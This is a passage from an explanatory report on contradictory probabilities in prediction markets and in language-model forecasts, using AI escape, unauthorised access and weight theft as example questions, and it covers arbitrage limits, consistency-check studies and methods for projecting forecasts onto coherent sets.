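They found that how long a trader waits for her money depends on whether the YES prices add up to more or less than $1. Polymarket lets her exchange NO contracts on several answers to one question for cash and YES contracts on the remaining answers. In the 108-cent example, she could exchange all three NO contracts for $2 immediately, before any fee. She can't exchange YES contracts this way, so if she buys a full set for 92 cents, she has to wait until the question settles.

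In a sample from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 profitable gaps that traders could cash in early and 2,098 that they couldn't. People's estimates for separate possibilities tend to add up to more than 100%, which should make the gaps that can be cashed in early more common. The comparison strongly suggests that traders remove contradictions much more reliably when they get paid immediately, although it isn't a controlled experiment.

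### What stops the trade

Fees can use up the profit from a small price gap. Polymarket charges traders who accept an existing offer a fee proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the contract's price, so the fee is highest at 50 cents. At an illustrative rate of 5%, buying two contracts near that price would cost about 2.5 cents in fees, most of a 3-cent gap. Polymarket doesn't charge these fees in markets on geopolitics and world events.

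Thin order books, with few contracts on offer, limit the profit even when the gap is wide. The trader also has to make two purchases, and the price of the second may move before she completes it, leaving her with an ordinary bet.

For long-dated contracts, the largest cost is usually the wait. Suppose a narrower contract costs 3 cents more than a wider one and both settle in four years. The two purchases cost 97 cents and return at least $1, a guaranteed gain of about 0.76% a year. Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on cash in December 2026. At that rate, the same 97 cents would grow to

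97 × 1.035⁴ ≈ 111.3 cents.

The trader would earn 3 cents by correcting the contradiction and 14.3 cents by leaving her money in the account. The possible $2 payout could make the trade worthwhile, but only if she thought there was more than an 11% chance that the wider event would happen without the narrower one, and she would then be relying on her own forecast. She might also be able to sell early if the gap closed, but it could also widen.

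Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on some positions. Kalshi pays 3.5% on open positions as well as cash, so trading on a 3-cent price gap there can be worthwhile even if the gap takes four years to close. But the rate can change, and a trader who expects a higher return from shares would still buy those instead. Polymarket has offered 4% on positions in certain markets "to keep long-term pricing accurate".

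Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested interest payments in simulated markets where language models did the trading. Traders put 75% of their wealth into the market when settlement was four days away, but only 17% when it was two years away. Paying interest raised the two-year figure to 62%. The longer wait shifted prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in an earlier study of real markets. Maresca varied only the delay and the interest, so the results don't show how long a price gap between linked contracts would last.

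Play money removes most of the incentive to correct inconsistent prices. On Manifold, the price for an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths was 56%, higher than the 55% for one with at least 1,000. A trader could have spent 99 units of play money for a guaranteed return of 100, but their own purchases would soon have closed the gap. Traders could not exploit the larger gap between 82% for self-replication and 70% for unauthorised access, because only the 82% was a market price.

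### Contracts that only look the same

A sure profit also depends on both contracts settling as the trader expects. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) used language models to match contracts across ten platforms. Even among the most heavily traded matched contracts, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from where they should have been after trading costs.

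Some of these matches were not exact. In the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket settled its contract when news networks declared a winner, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration. Before election night, prices on the two sites differed by an average of about 3 cents and sometimes by 7. A trader could buy YES on Trump at Polymarket and NO at Kalshi, but would lose both bets if the networks declared him the loser and he still took office. That was very unlikely, but even a small risk of losing both bets could offset much of a 3-cent profit.

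In a more ordinary example, Kalshi's contract on New York City's highest temperature used a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's used one at LaGuardia Airport. Both the matching system and the person checking it treated the contracts as equivalent.

Even contracts in one market may not fit the assumed logic. Saguillo and colleagues mention the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, which Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi both won, although Polymarket's rules allowed only one correct answer. Questions on AI break-ins are more prone to such problems because their conditions on reporting and independence differ.

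### Reading long-dated AI prices

The calculation in the four-year example can be reversed to find the largest gap that could last without offering a better return than interest. If money earns an annual rate r and the contracts settle in t years, that gap is 1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵗ dollars. This assumes that the platform pays no interest on positions and that the trader has to wait until settlement.

| Time to settlement | Limit at 3.5% a year | Limit at 7% a year |
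|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.4 cents | 6.5 cents |
| 4 years | 12.9 cents | 23.7 cents |
| 10 years | 29.1 cents | 49.2 cents |
| 20 years | 49.7 cents | 74.2 cents |

So even if the 82% and 70% were prices of real-money contracts with four years to run, a trader who wanted a sure profit would have no good reason to correct them. A gap that size could persist even if traders had noticed it and none of them held contradictory beliefs.

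The wait for a contract to pay out also distorts single prices. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, NO cost about 96 cents, which, read as a probability, implied a 4% chance that he would. Traders could have been almost certain he would not and still not wanted to lock up 96 cents to earn 4. The study estimates from other near-certain contracts that traders wanted an average return of roughly 3–7% a year.

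A price of 10 cents for an AI catastrophe within four years can persist even if everyone thinks it impossible, because buying NO for 90 cents would earn 10 cents, while interest at 3.5% would earn about 13. Someone who buys YES ties up only 10 cents and forgoes much less interest, so the price tends to stay too high. For human extinction, prices are also biased downward, because nobody would be left to collect on a YES contract.

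### One market maker for all the questions

Another approach is to make contradictory prices impossible. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003), one automated market maker prices every combination of answers. It keeps a probability for each atom and calculates all other prices from them. Under the logarithmic rule, the price of atom i is

exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b),

where qᵢ is the number of outstanding contracts that pay if atom i comes true. The constant b determines how much a trade moves the price.

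Buying a contract on escape adds the same amount to q for every atom that includes escape, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and the others shrink. Here are two possible trades, each starting from the earlier table of atoms for escape and unauthorised access:

| | Start | Trader raises escape to 50% | Trader raises escape given access to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 28% | 46.7% | 40% |
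| Access only | 52% | 37.1% | 40% |
| Escape only | 2% | 3.3% | 2% |
| Neither | 18% | 12.9% | 18% |
| Total for access | 80% | 83.8% | 80% |
| Total for escape | 30% | 50% | 42% |

A trader who bets on escape also raises the price of access, because escape usually involves access. If the trader instead bets on escape only if there is access, the price of access doesn't move. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that only logarithmic rules leave the price of the condition unchanged in this way. A trader who knows how AI systems escape can therefore correct the conditional forecast without betting on how likely access is.

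Exact prices are hard to compute because the sum in the denominator has a term for every atom, and each new question can double the number of atoms. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that exact pricing is #P-hard even when traders can make only a few simple kinds of bet. Exact pricing is therefore at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, which can be much harder than finding one.

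To see why, suppose a puzzle consists of many conditions, each of the form "A or B happens", and traders buy a very large number of contracts on each condition. The atoms that meet every condition then have equal prices, and all the others are worth almost nothing. If an atom that solves the puzzle costs one thousandth of a dollar, there are about a thousand solutions. A fast way to calculate exact prices would therefore also be a fast way to count solutions, and no fast way to count them is known. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a wider class of market makers.

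Some restricted markets have fast, exact methods for calculating prices. *Parimutuel Betting on Permutations* (2008) describes one that stores the prices as a network of conditional probabilities. Larger markets can use approximate prices, but errors can make those prices contradict one another again. Hanson's 2003 paper discusses how to stop calculation errors from turning the market maker into a "money pump" that traders can exploit repeatedly.

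An ordinary laptop can exactly price every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, so computing power isn't the obstacle for a small set of AI questions. The operator would first have to decide which combinations are possible, for example whether an AI can spread to 50 devices without breaking into any of them. Traders would still have to lock up their money for years, so prices could be badly out of date even if they were fully consistent with one another.

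## Tests of language models as forecasters

Language models now forecast about as well as the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far from statistically significant. Professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Bots also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark, which uses questions from prediction markets and public statistics.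 However, the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024.

Most of this evidence concerns elections, wars and prices over the following weeks or months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that there is less data on how AI forecasters handle long-term or very strange events, which include most AI disasters. Nobody can score a forecast about 2030 yet. Researchers can test a model on old questions, but its training data may include the answers, and no old questions cover successful AI takeovers. Consistency checks avoid these problems because they don't depend on outcomes.

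### Early tests

A highly skilled model can still be inconsistent. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. They rotated and mirrored 200,000 pawnless positions, which doesn't change who should win. In 0.6% of the positions, the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

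They also gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its complement add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
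| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on every check except the last, Bayes' rule, where both sides of the equation should equal the probability that A and B both happen. The comparison between checks is a little unfair because Bayes' rule had a lower threshold for a strong violation. For complements and rewordings, Fluri and colleagues counted a violation as strong if the gap exceeded 20 percentage points. For Bayes' rule, they took the square root of the gap first, so anything above 4 points counted.

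Randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test, judging by how much the answers varied when exactly the same question was asked four times. Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together cut its violations on complements to 2.9%, but its violations on Bayes' rule rose to 68.6%. With only 51 sets of questions, that rise could be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't make the model more consistent in general.

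Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for the human pattern of errors in four models from 2023. They asked for probabilities about 24 pairs of events in 2025, half of them about English weather. As Costello and Watts had done with people, they then added and subtracted the answers in combinations that should equal zero. Combinations that added as many probabilities as they subtracted came close to zero. Those that added one more than they subtracted came out too high, and those that added two more came out higher still.

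Both theories from the human experiments, random misreading and the Bayesian sampler, predict this pattern. A forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question would also produce it, because P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) would then be 50% instead of zero. The larger models deviated less than the smaller ones, but none was fully coherent.

### The ten-check test

Paleka and colleagues built an automatic test around their logarithmic measure, which expresses a contradiction as a guaranteed profit. They collected 242 usable questions from Metaculus and Manifold that resolved in mid-2024. They also had a language model write questions from news articles, and used 1,000 of these questions to study accuracy. GPT-4o then combined the base questions into linked ones, such as "A and B" or "B, given A". Another model call rated how relevant the paired questions were to each other,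 to exclude combinations such as the value of SpaceX given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A further call rejected linked questions that didn't have the intended logic.

The researchers then asked the forecasting model each question separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Most models answered 500 sets of questions for each of ten checks. A set failed if it scored 0.01 or more on the logarithmic measure.

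The table shows how often two OpenAI models failed. o1-mini answered the questions from the forecasting websites and the news, and GPT-4o answered a separate set about events before 2028.

| Rule | o1-mini, websites | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% | 7% |
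| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| P(A and B) lies within its bounds | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| P(A or B) lies within its bounds | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A) | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| The same product rule with three events | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Total probability | 47% | 45% | 35% |

Paleka and colleagues describe o1-mini as one of the best reasoning models of its time, but it failed about half of the checks on complements. Both models did best on nested events and on the bounds for the probability that two events both happen. These rules are inequalities, which are easier to satisfy than the equations that make up most of the list. A low failure rate on nested events is therefore weaker evidence of coherent thinking than the same rate on complements would be.

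*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books against AI agents, treats the rewording check as a precondition for the other checks. Bets pay out on events, so if a model's probability for an event depends on how the event is described, the other checks have no single probability to test. Support theory gives a similar account of human judgement, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves.

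All these models are from 2024, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how the best forecasters of late 2026 would do. The 2028 questions may stay useful for longer. Paleka and colleagues generated 900 of them, on subjects such as whether Switzerland will vote on joining the European Union, and turned them into 3,000 sets of related questions. Even if the questions appear in a model's training data, the model can't memorise the outcomes, because there are none yet. But a developer could train a model specifically to pass the consistency checks, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping part of any future version secret.

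*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used these sets to compare a small open model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training as a forecaster. The average violation fell by 67% for nested events and 33% for rewordings, but rose for complements.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues could also check whether the more consistent forecasters were more accurate, because the outcomes of the 2024 questions were known. They compared 14 combinations of model and prompt on the website questions and 12 on the news questions. A positive correlation in this table means that forecasters with larger consistency violations had worse Brier scores.

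| Check | Websites | News |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Bounds on "both" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Complements | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Bounds on "either" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The product rule may do well because an uninformative forecaster, such as one who answers 50% to everything, can't pass it, since 50% × 50% is 25%. The study calculated 40 correlations, using two measures and two sets of questions for each check. The 0.92 is the highest of them, so a repeat of the study would probably find a lower correlation for this rule.

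Taken literally, the correlation of −0.36 for complements means that less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. With 12 forecasters, a correlation that far from zero would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The logarithmic measure may also have contributed, because it penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. A model that gives 45% to both an event and its complement scores 0.010, while one that gives them 5% and 85% scores 0.030, although both pairs total 90%. Confident forecasts are often more accurate, so a good forecaster can have a larger violation.

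A more serious problem is that stronger models tend to do better at everything, so a large model with recent knowledge may be both more accurate and more consistent without either quality causing the other. To gauge this, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with errors on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, a little below the 0.62 and 0.49 they found between Brier scores and all ten consistency checks together. Consistency therefore seems to give some information beyond general ability, but these differences are small for so few forecasters. When the researchers made a model more consistent by adjusting its answers, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

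Comparing answers from the same model removes the effect of general ability. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) makes this comparison for seven recent models, using puzzles that have exact correct probabilities. In one kind of puzzle, the model reads reports on a claim from several news sources, along with each source's record of past accuracy. In separate sessions, it then estimates how likely the claim is to be true, how likely one source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is to be true if that source is careful and if it is careless.

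Suppose the model gives 60% to the source being careful, 90% to the claim if it is careful, and 50% to the claim if it is careless. By the total-probability rule, the claim should get 60% × 90% + 40% × 50% = 74%. If the model's direct answer is 80%, Potash measures the gap as the difference in log-odds:

ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 0.34.

Near 50%, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The last two columns of the table give the average error of the direct answer, also in log-odds.

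| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Error when gap is at most 0.1 | Error when gap is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
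| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

Every model made larger errors on the puzzles where it contradicted itself. The figures for the two most coherent models are unreliable because GPT-6.1 Sol had only two gaps above 0.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had only four. Part of the relationship is guaranteed, because two very different answers to one question can't both be close to the truth. For the same reason, the check can reveal errors to someone who doesn't know the truth.

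A gap between a model's direct answer and the figure calculated from its separate estimates doesn't show which is less accurate. When Gemini's two figures differed, the calculated one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer was usually closer.

Potash also asked some of the puzzles in three wordings to separate lasting contradictions from noise. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but most of GLM's came from answers that changed with the wording, which averaging would reduce. Gemini's contradictions mostly stayed the same. The persistent figures are rough, and those for Opus, Grok and GLM are statistically compatible with zero. (They are also a root mean square over fewer puzzles, so they can exceed the average gap.)

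The models rarely contradicted themselves when the puzzle stated every number and only required a calculation, and they nearly always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%. The largest contradictions came when they had to turn phrases such as "most sources are careful" into numbers and judge a claim made up of several parts. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give such claims higher probabilities than their own estimates implied, which resembles the conjunction fallacy, but Gemini tended to give lower ones. Longer reasoning didn't help. DeepSeek used about 17,000 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while the two most coherent models used 400 to 500.

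### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar ran a much larger test in September 2026, using the arbitrage profit as their measure. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an earlier paper by Andrews alone, had proposed testing language models this way. Andrews and Sarkar chose two stocks for each of 50 trading days between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days.

For each stock-day, the researchers showed the model the stock's last 60 daily returns, without naming the stock, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below it. These ranges, alone or combined, give 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The model answered a question about each event in a separate session.

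The earlier example of 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges, but 81.67% for the two combined, comes from this test. A bettor can buy a third of a contract on each of the two ranges and sell a third of a contract on the combined range. He pays 26.11 cents and receives 27.22 cents. If the return falls in either range, he collects a third of a dollar and pays out the same amount. If it falls outside both, nobody pays anything. He keeps 1.11 cents in either case. The nearest coherent forecasts are about 41.1%, 39.4% and 80.6%, each 1.11 points from the original answer.

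That set was unusually incoherent for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that the researchers used for most of their experiments. Its average profit was 0.0021 per dollar staked, and the profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. The model gave its answers to four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, too little to explain even the average.

The differences between the 15 models were far larger in coherence than in accuracy:

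| | Lowest | Highest | Pairs of models the measure can tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit | 0.0021 | 0.1994 | 101 of 105 |
| Brier score | 0.1966 | 0.2157 | 32 of 105 |

Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest profit, nearly a hundred times that of GPT-OSS-120B, which had the lowest. A profit as high as Mistral's means that, on an average stock-day, at least one of the model's 14 probabilities was off by about 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B had a lower profit than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer and more capable. This may be partly because each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting.

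The narrow range of Brier scores is less surprising, because next-day returns are very hard to predict. For an event with true probability p, no forecaster can expect a score below p(1 − p), and for these returns that minimum makes up nearly all of the expected score. If returns followed a bell curve, someone who knew nothing else about the stock would expect to score about 0.205, roughly in the middle of the models' range.

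FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, found a smaller difference of the same kind among nine AI agents. It could tell apart 26 of the 36 pairs using a consistency measure and 22 using Brier scores. But telling two forecasters apart this way is useful only if the more consistent one also tends to forecast better. In Andrews and Sarkar's test it usually did, and the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91. Like the correlations in the ten-check test, this one was calculated across different models, so general ability could explain much of it.

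### More links, more contradictions

Contradictions grew when the questions had more logical connections. The researchers showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks together and asked about each one separately, then about all 16 combinations of their ranges. Including the combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the average profit for a single stock. Questions that linked returns on several days had a similar effect.

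Since adding events can never lower the arbitrage profit, some of that increase might come from the number of questions. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely they were linked. In the closely linked sets, some of the probabilities had to add up to another. With two stocks, for example, the chances that stock A falls sharply while stock B lands in each of its four ranges must add up to the chance that stock A falls sharply. With two days, the chance of a sharp fall on both days plus the chance of one on only the first day must equal the chance of one on the first day. The loosely linked sets had no complete sum of this kind. Profits were higher in the closely linked sets by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

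A set of AI questions with many overlaps should therefore produce more contradictions than a few separate ones, even from the same model.

### What the prompt changes

The researchers also changed the prompt while keeping the 14 events the same.

| Change | Effect on GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| State how often past returns fell in each range | Falls |
| Tell the model to count this itself | Rises a lot |
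| Name the company | Rises slightly |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Rises a lot |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Falls |
| Ask about two events together when neither contains the other | Rises |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Falls almost to zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Falls slightly |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Usually rises, up to about tenfold |

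The first two rows look odd together, since both prompts encourage the model to start from past frequencies. The results may differ because all 14 sessions start from the same numbers when the prompt states the frequencies, while a model that counts for itself can make a different mistake in each session. A headline could cause a similar problem if the model gives it more weight in some sessions than in others.

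The remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The two with the largest effects were one about feeling optimistic and one about a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut-feeling remark could make linked forecasts contradict each other. Suppose the model would otherwise give an event a 30% chance of happening and a 70% chance of not happening, but the remark moves each answer a fifth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 38% and 70%, which add up to 108%. A bettor could then guarantee a profit of 4 cents per dollar staked, about twenty times the usual average for this model.

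Averaging helped little because the answers varied so little. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Yet a remark about coffee made its answers less coherent, so an answer can be repeatable without reflecting a stable belief about the stock. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match what it believes. *Revealed Rationality* recommends giving a model one fixed role throughout a test, because it isn't clear that the model's probabilities should agree across roles.

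Asking all 14 questions together nearly removed the contradictions. The model can evidently make its probabilities consistent when it sees the questions side by side, much as people did better with the Linda problem when they could see that one statement contained the other. The new probabilities aren't necessarily more accurate, though. Asking the questions together also doesn't help when different users ask linked questions in separate conversations, which is the situation the researchers wanted to imitate.

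Questions about returns on a single day two, five and ten years later gave average profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. These were about four times the next-day figure but showed no sign of rising between two years and ten. The distance in time may matter less than the longer instructions, which asked the model to assume the stock would still be listed.

A model can use 60 past stock returns to estimate the chance of a sharp fall, but it has no such record of AI escapes. Potash's results suggest that contradictions are more common when a model has to form its own numbers from verbal evidence, so the stock test could understate the problem for AI questions. The experiments on prompts and links also used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which answered 345,500 of the 365,100 total queries. Another model might respond differently to headlines or remarks, and the ranking of the 15 models might change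 with the prompt.

### Forecasters that search the news

AI forecasters used in practice usually search for information before they answer. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 access to news published before each question's release date. They tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026 and on linked questions written by another model.

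| Rule | Average violation | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its complement add up to 100% | 0.047 (squared) | 22 points |
| Three or more exclusive answers add up to 100% | 0.224 (squared) | 47 points |
| The narrower of two nested events is no more likely | 0.019 | 2 points |

The equivalents for the first two rows are calculated by squaring errors and later taking a square root, so a few very large errors could account for much of their size. Squaring also removes the sign, so the equivalents don't show whether the totals were too high or too low. As in the ten-check test, the forecasts were most consistent on nesting.

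These numbers seem to conflict with Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company. The essay says that AI agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, but that they sometimes fail to apply probability correctly. The conflict may be partly because GPT-5.1 dates from 2025 and newer models, like those in Potash's test, are better at simple sums. A model may also know the rule but have no chance to use it. If it answers each question in a separate session, after a separate search, it may base its probabilities for an event and its complement on different articles.

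### Questions about AI

None of these studies reports separate results for AI risks. The closest are a few of Zhu and Griffiths' questions, such as whether generative AI would be a trillion-dollar market by 2025 and whether doctors could prescribe antibiotics designed by AI.

Astral Codex Ten describes asking two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. These forecasts come from different systems, so they don't contradict each other. A researcher could test one system for consistency by also asking it about a treaty to slow AI with any kind of enforcement, which must be at least as likely.

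As with the Istanbul forecasts, the ten-check test would miss many contradictions between such small probabilities. If a system gave 2.2% to the treaty with cryptographic checks but only 1% to a treaty with any enforcement, the violation would be about 0.002, below the threshold of 0.01. The check would fail only if the probability of the narrower treaty reached about 4%, four times that of the wider one. A test for rare disasters needs a lower threshold or a measure based on ratios.

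A proper consistency test on AI risks would be inexpensive. Escape, unauthorised access and theft of a model's weights can occur in any combination, including none of them, which gives eight possible outcomes. These outcomes can be grouped into 254 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for one forecast from FutureSearch, so forecasts for all 254 would cost about $2,000 at that price. Writing the questions would take more care, because a model that interprets "escape" broadly in one session and narrowly in the next would seem to contradict itself even if its view of the risks hadn't changed.

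## Methods of correction and how well they work

Nobody earns money by correcting a contradiction between two posted forecasts, so someone has to do it deliberately. Anyone who wants to use a set of linked AI forecasts together can follow six steps:

1. Compare the questions' resolution criteria and deadlines, and ask for new forecasts if the old ones date from different months.
2. List the atoms, leaving out any combination of answers that the criteria rule out.
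3. Run the checks, either by hand with the rules of probability or with a linear program that covers all the atoms.
4. Show the forecasters each contradiction and let them revise their numbers.
5. Project whatever is still incoherent, which means replacing it with the nearest coherent set.
6. Publish the original and corrected forecasts together, along with any weights used in the projection.

The projection comes late because it makes the same adjustment whether a forecaster made a mistake or read a question differently. For example, it changes forecasts of 82% for self-replication and 70% for unauthorised access to 76% for both. If the forecaster was thinking of an AI that spreads over rented servers, which needs no unauthorised access, her original forecasts were consistent and the projection only made them worse.

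### A projection with four questions

Suppose a forecaster gives the following probabilities for events before 2030: 70% for unauthorised access, 65% for theft of a leading model's weights, 68% for at least one of the two, and 40% for both. The 68% is already too low, because "at least one" can't be less likely than access alone. The four numbers also break an equation. If neither event happens, the number of events is zero, and so is the number of yes answers to "either" and "both". If one event happens there is one yes answer, and if both happen there are two. So in every possible outcome, and therefore on average,

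P(access) + P(theft) = P(either) + P(both).

Her first two probabilities add up to 135% and her last two to 108%, which leaves a gap of 27 points.

It's best to ask the forecaster about the contradiction first. Her 70% and 65% for the two events and 40% for "both" imply 95% for "either", and seeing that figure may make her realise that the 40% was wrong. She might explain that in most futures where thieves get the weights, AI systems are also breaking into computers. If she raises "both" to 60% and "either" to 75%, all four numbers are consistent and her forecasts for access and theft don't change.

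If she can't be reached, the 27-point gap has to be closed by calculation. Lowering each of the first two numbers and raising each of the last two by 6.75 points closes it. Equal changes have the smallest sum of squares (4 × 6.75² ≈ 182, compared with 27² = 729 for changing a single number), so this gives the nearest set of numbers that satisfies the equation.

| | Stated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
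| Unauthorised access | 70% | 63.25% |
| Theft of weights | 65% | 58.25% |
| Either | 68% | 74.75% |
| Both | 40% | 46.75% |

To confirm that the corrected set is coherent, we need to fill in the atoms:

| | Theft | No theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 46.75% | 16.5% | 63.25% |
| No unauthorised access | 11.5% | 25.25% | 36.75% |
| Total | 58.25% | 41.75% | 100% |

No cell is negative, so the correction is finished. It reduces her total squared error over the four questions by 4 × 0.0675², or about 0.018, whichever combination of outcomes occurs. Her original total would have been between 0.67 and 1.53, so the improvement is 1–3%.

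Sharing the gap equally can produce a negative probability. With forecasts of 5% for access, 60% for theft, 90% for either and 4% for both, it gives −3.25% for both. The nearest coherent set has 0% for both and shares the remaining gap equally among the other three numbers, giving 13.3% for access, 68.3% for theft and 81.7% for either. Standard quadratic programming software, which minimises squared distances under linear constraints, handles such cases automatically.

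Projection can also change a probability that the forecaster was never asked for. The forecaster's original answers imply a 57% chance of theft given unauthorised access (40 out of 70), while the corrected answers imply 74% (46.75 out of 63.25). Someone who plans security spending around that conditional probability would be relying on a figure that comes more from the correction method than from the forecaster.

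### Whom to trust

Equal changes make sense only if all four estimates are equally reliable. If they aren't, each squared change can be multiplied by a weight wᵢ, which is larger for estimates that deserve more trust. The change to each number is then

gap × (1/wᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/wⱼ).

| Estimates given more weight | Access | Theft | Either | Both | Theft given access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.25% | 58.25% | 74.75% | 46.75% | 74% |
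| Access and theft, by four times | 67.3% | 62.3% | 78.8% | 50.8% | 75% |
| Either and both, by four times | 59.2% | 54.2% | 70.7% | 42.7% | 72% |
| Access, left unchanged | 70% | 56% | 77% | 49% | 70% |
| Both, left unchanged | 61% | 56% | 77% | 40% | 66% |

All five sets are coherent, with probabilities of unauthorised access from 59% to 70%, so coherence alone is no reason to prefer one row to another. The forecasts of single events may deserve more trust, because people find combinations harder to judge. But the forecaster may have taken the 65% for theft from a headline and thought hard about how the two events would occur together.

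Hess and Levine show how weights could be set in an ideal case, where each expert has watched an event happen or not in a number of independent trials and reports the proportion. A projection that weights each expert by the number of trials then gives the most likely true probabilities. If one expert saw a security team stop 3 attacks out of 10 and another saw it stop 60 out of 100, the combined estimate is 63 out of 110, or 57%. No one has observed that many attempts by AI systems to escape, so weights for AI forecasts are mostly judgements about the forecasters.

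The measure of distance matters too, especially for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a model's weights first get out through theft, 45% that they first get out through a leak, and 5% that they don't get out at all. These add up to 110%. The projection based on squared changes subtracts 3.3 points from each, leaving 56.7%, 41.7% and 1.7%, so the smallest probability loses two thirds of its value. Hess and Levine also analyse a distance based on the logarithmic score, which moves the log-odds of every answer by the same amount and gives 55.4%, 40.4% and 4.2%. The logarithmic version seems safer for small probabilities of disaster, since few people would want a small inconsistency among the likely outcomes to remove most of the probability of an unlikely one.

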